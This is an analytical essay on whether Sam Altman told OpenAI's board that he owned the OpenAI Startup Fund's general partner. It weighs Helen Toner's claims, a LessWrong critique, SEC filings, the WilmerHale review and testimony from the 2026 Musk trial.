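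In February 2024, OpenAI explained Altman's ownership to Axios by citing speed and its own unusual structure. In May 2026, Altman again gave tax as the reason. Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the Musk trial live for The Verge, reported his testimony that he had never received any money from the fund. He said he had held the general partner position temporarily as "the only person on the executive team without OpenAI equity", and that giving it to anyone else would have had adverse tax consequences.

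These explanations are less contradictory than they look. If an executive had to own the general partner, and owning it alongside OpenAI shares would have created a tax problem, then Altman was both the quick choice and the tax-efficient one. OpenAI may have meant this when it told Axios about its "structure". But the tax problem only explains why the owner was Altman rather than a colleague, not why the owner had to be a person. OpenAI already had a company, OpenAI GP LLC, that existed to manage another entity on the nonprofit's behalf. There may also have been a good tax reason to use a person instead of a company, but Altman's answer, as Lopatto reported it, did not include one.

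Whatever the reason was, the directors heard it two years late and in more than one version. Keen On America, another podcast that interviewed Hagey, lists the fund as a significant factor in the board's distrust of Altman and quotes a phrase about the board seeing "a pattern of deliberate deception". A director who already doubted Altman could easily have seen the change of explanation as part of that pattern, but the change could equally have come from executives who had not been involved in 2021 and were guessing.

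The New York Times reported in March 2024 that some directors had feared Altman was using the fund to avoid the nonprofit's oversight. That concern would apply even if the fund paid him nothing. Because Altman owned the fund's general partner, the board could get reports on the fund's deals or limit them only if he agreed or a contract required it. Still, Toner did not name any investment that the board would have stopped, and the arrangement could have weakened oversight even if no one intended it to.

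### Do public filings count as telling the board?

One defence of Altman is that his role was never secret. The fund's filings on the SEC's website had named him since 2021, and someone trying to hide the ownership from his own board would be very unlikely to leave it there.

This is a fair but limited point about motive. The forms were compulsory, so filing them was not a sign of openness. They were also unlikely to alert a director. A director who found Altman's name on Form D would have seen roughly what one expects when a chief executive signs for a company fund. Only Form ADV would have revealed the owner, and a director had no reason to look up the ownership of something that OpenAI presented as its own. The forms were usable by people who had a reason to check them, and The Decoder and other outlets reported the 2024 transfer from the same kind of filing.

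Directors normally rely on the chief executive to tell them who owns a fund like this, particularly when he is the owner. They also have to inform themselves, and this board could have asked about the ownership when OpenAI announced the fund. If The Information reported the ownership in July 2023, its subscribers may have known about it before the board did.

So the filings make it less likely that Altman deliberately planned to deceive the board, but he still failed to tell the directors that he owned the fund, which is all that Toner alleged about it.

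### "Independent", and "no equity in OpenAI"

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the most careful public case against Toner's third claim. It goes through her statements one at a time and reports that a search found no public occasion on which Altman had said he had no financial interest in OpenAI.

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman said he loved his current job, and Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI."

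The post offers two readings of Altman's reply. On the charitable one, it was a short, literally true answer to a half-joking question. On the other, he must have expected the subject to come up, and should have added that he was an active investor with many indirect interests in the company's success. The post is undecided between them. On the fund, it cites OpenAI's statement that Altman had no financial interest in it, and considers a lie unlikely while the SEC was investigating the company. It ends with "Overall: shrug."

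The post is right that Altman's Senate answer is weak evidence for Toner's claim. He said he had no equity in OpenAI, and the fund owned shares in other companies, such as Descript and Harvey. He could have owned the whole fund and taken all its profit, and his answer would still have been true. Keen On America says he owned the fund "despite" claiming to have no equity, and TWiT also contrasts the fund with his testimony, which it paraphrases as a claim to have no financial stake in OpenAI. Both confuse an interest in the fund with an interest in OpenAI.

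The Senate answer did leave out a separate interest, Altman's indirect stake in OpenAI through an investment by his old accelerator, Y Combinator. He acknowledged the stake at the trial in May 2026, according to Tech Brew, after Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that he had misled the Senate. Altman's lawyers then filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

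Toner may have been thinking of what Altman said in board meetings, which a web search would not find. Altman also counted as an independent director. Rude Vulture reports testimony that he did, and adds that the label usually applies to people without significant financial ties to the organisation.

Whether owning the fund affected Altman's status as an independent director depends on the definition of "independent." At most companies a chief executive cannot be an independent director, because the company employs him and the board is supposed to supervise him. Altman would have failed that test even if the fund had never existed. OpenAI's public description of its structure in 2023 used a narrower test, under which independent directors did not hold equity in OpenAI. The same description disclosed Altman's indirect interest through Y Combinator. He qualified under this test, and owning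 the fund did not change that. His ownership is decisive only under an intermediate test that counts any business tie that might sway a director's vote.

Altman's ownership of the fund might have swayed board votes on matters such as whether to give its portfolio startups earlier access to a model, or whether OpenAI should start a competing fund. In either case, Altman would have owned the firm affected. If he earned nothing from that firm, his bias would have been smaller, but he would still have had a position to protect.

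The best reply to the LessWrong post is therefore about disclosure more than money. A board can't check that an arrangement pays its chief executive nothing unless it knows the arrangement exists. By not mentioning the fund, Altman in effect decided for the directors that it was harmless. The post partly concedes this, saying one might expect him to have told the board about the arrangement even if OpenAI's account is true. It leaves open whether his failure to do so was a mistake or part of a habit.

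David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the trial that it was unacceptable for a chief executive not to give a nonprofit board complete and reliable information (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that its version of the facts was correct. But the principle is not controversial, and disclosure would have taken little effort. OpenAI's website already mentioned the Y Combinator stake, which the deposition witness remembered seeing there "for as long as I can remember", and one more sentence could have covered the fund.

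### What Altman and the new board said in reply

In an interview the day after the podcast, Altman said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. He also answered her complaint that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, saying that OpenAI had expected a low-key release and had discussed its wider release plans with the board. The LessWrong evaluation quotes this answer in full but includes no comparable answer about the fund. His general disagreement might cover the fund, or only the examples that bothered him more.

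Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after Altman's return, said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He pointed to the employees who had wanted Altman back and to an outside review of the dismissal. None of this contradicts what Toner said about the fund. Taylor was not a director when Altman set it up or when the old board learned that Altman owned it, so he had no first-hand knowledge with which to dispute her account.

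The outside review could be much more useful. The law firm WilmerHale conducted it for a committee of Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. It found a "breakdown in trust" between the board and Altman, and concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

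The summary of WilmerHale's review does not mention the fund. WilmerHale found that the old board did not fire Altman over concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. None of these categories covers who owned the fund or whether Altman told the directors. WilmerHale also found that the old board had accurately described its reasons in its public announcement, where it said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. WilmerHale therefore confirmed that candour was the board's real complaint, but did not say whether the complaint was justified.

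WilmerHale's full findings might have settled the matter, but there may be no document to release. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, told The Verge that the findings were "kept to oral briefings" (*Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*). It is also unclear who received those briefings. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that every director who joined after his return had received one, and a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", according to excerpts quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*.

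This also undercuts an argument in the LessWrong post, written two years earlier. The post counted at least five people who had presumably read the WilmerHale report and still wanted Altman in charge. WilmerHale never wrote a report, so they cannot have read one, and some of them may not have heard the findings either.

OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy along with the review, but neither its announcement nor the Reuters report (Tong and Tiwary, 2024) gave the policy's terms. OpenAI did not say whether the policy required executives to tell the board about any entity they own that uses OpenAI's name, a rule that would have covered the fund. The transfer to Hathaway followed within three weeks, so the new board had presumably at least discussed the fund.

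Congress has since taken an interest in OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rules. In a letter to Altman dated May 8, 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) said it was investigating potential conflicts where nonprofits' capital is invested in startups. The fund would not fit that description well, because its money came from outside limited partners, not from the nonprofit.

### What the 2026 evidence adds

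The trial produced a lot of testimony about Altman's honesty but little about the fund. In video testimony, Toner said the directors had talked of "a pattern of behavior" involving his candour and his resistance to oversight, and that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, covered both but did not mention the fund. McCauley said in her deposition that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman was telling it. The Mendocino Voice's account of that deposition did not mention the fund either.

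The timing suggests that the fund added to existing distrust. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal. His doubts therefore dated back to late 2022, well before the dinner party.

The New Yorker's investigation, published in April 2026, drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found its rival Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes its description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Farrow and Marantz also wrote that neither set of documents contained a smoking gun. The alleged pattern makes it more believable that Altman would leave the board uninformed about the fund,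 but it is weak evidence of what he said in 2021.

Under cross-examination, Altman denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying" and attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. When Molo raised OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had invested, Altman said that his conflicts were fully disclosed and that he had recused himself where appropriate. If he meant to include the fund, he was contradicting Toner under oath. But Molo had asked about companies that did business with OpenAI, and the report of the exchange in The Mendocino Voice (2026) does not mention the fund.
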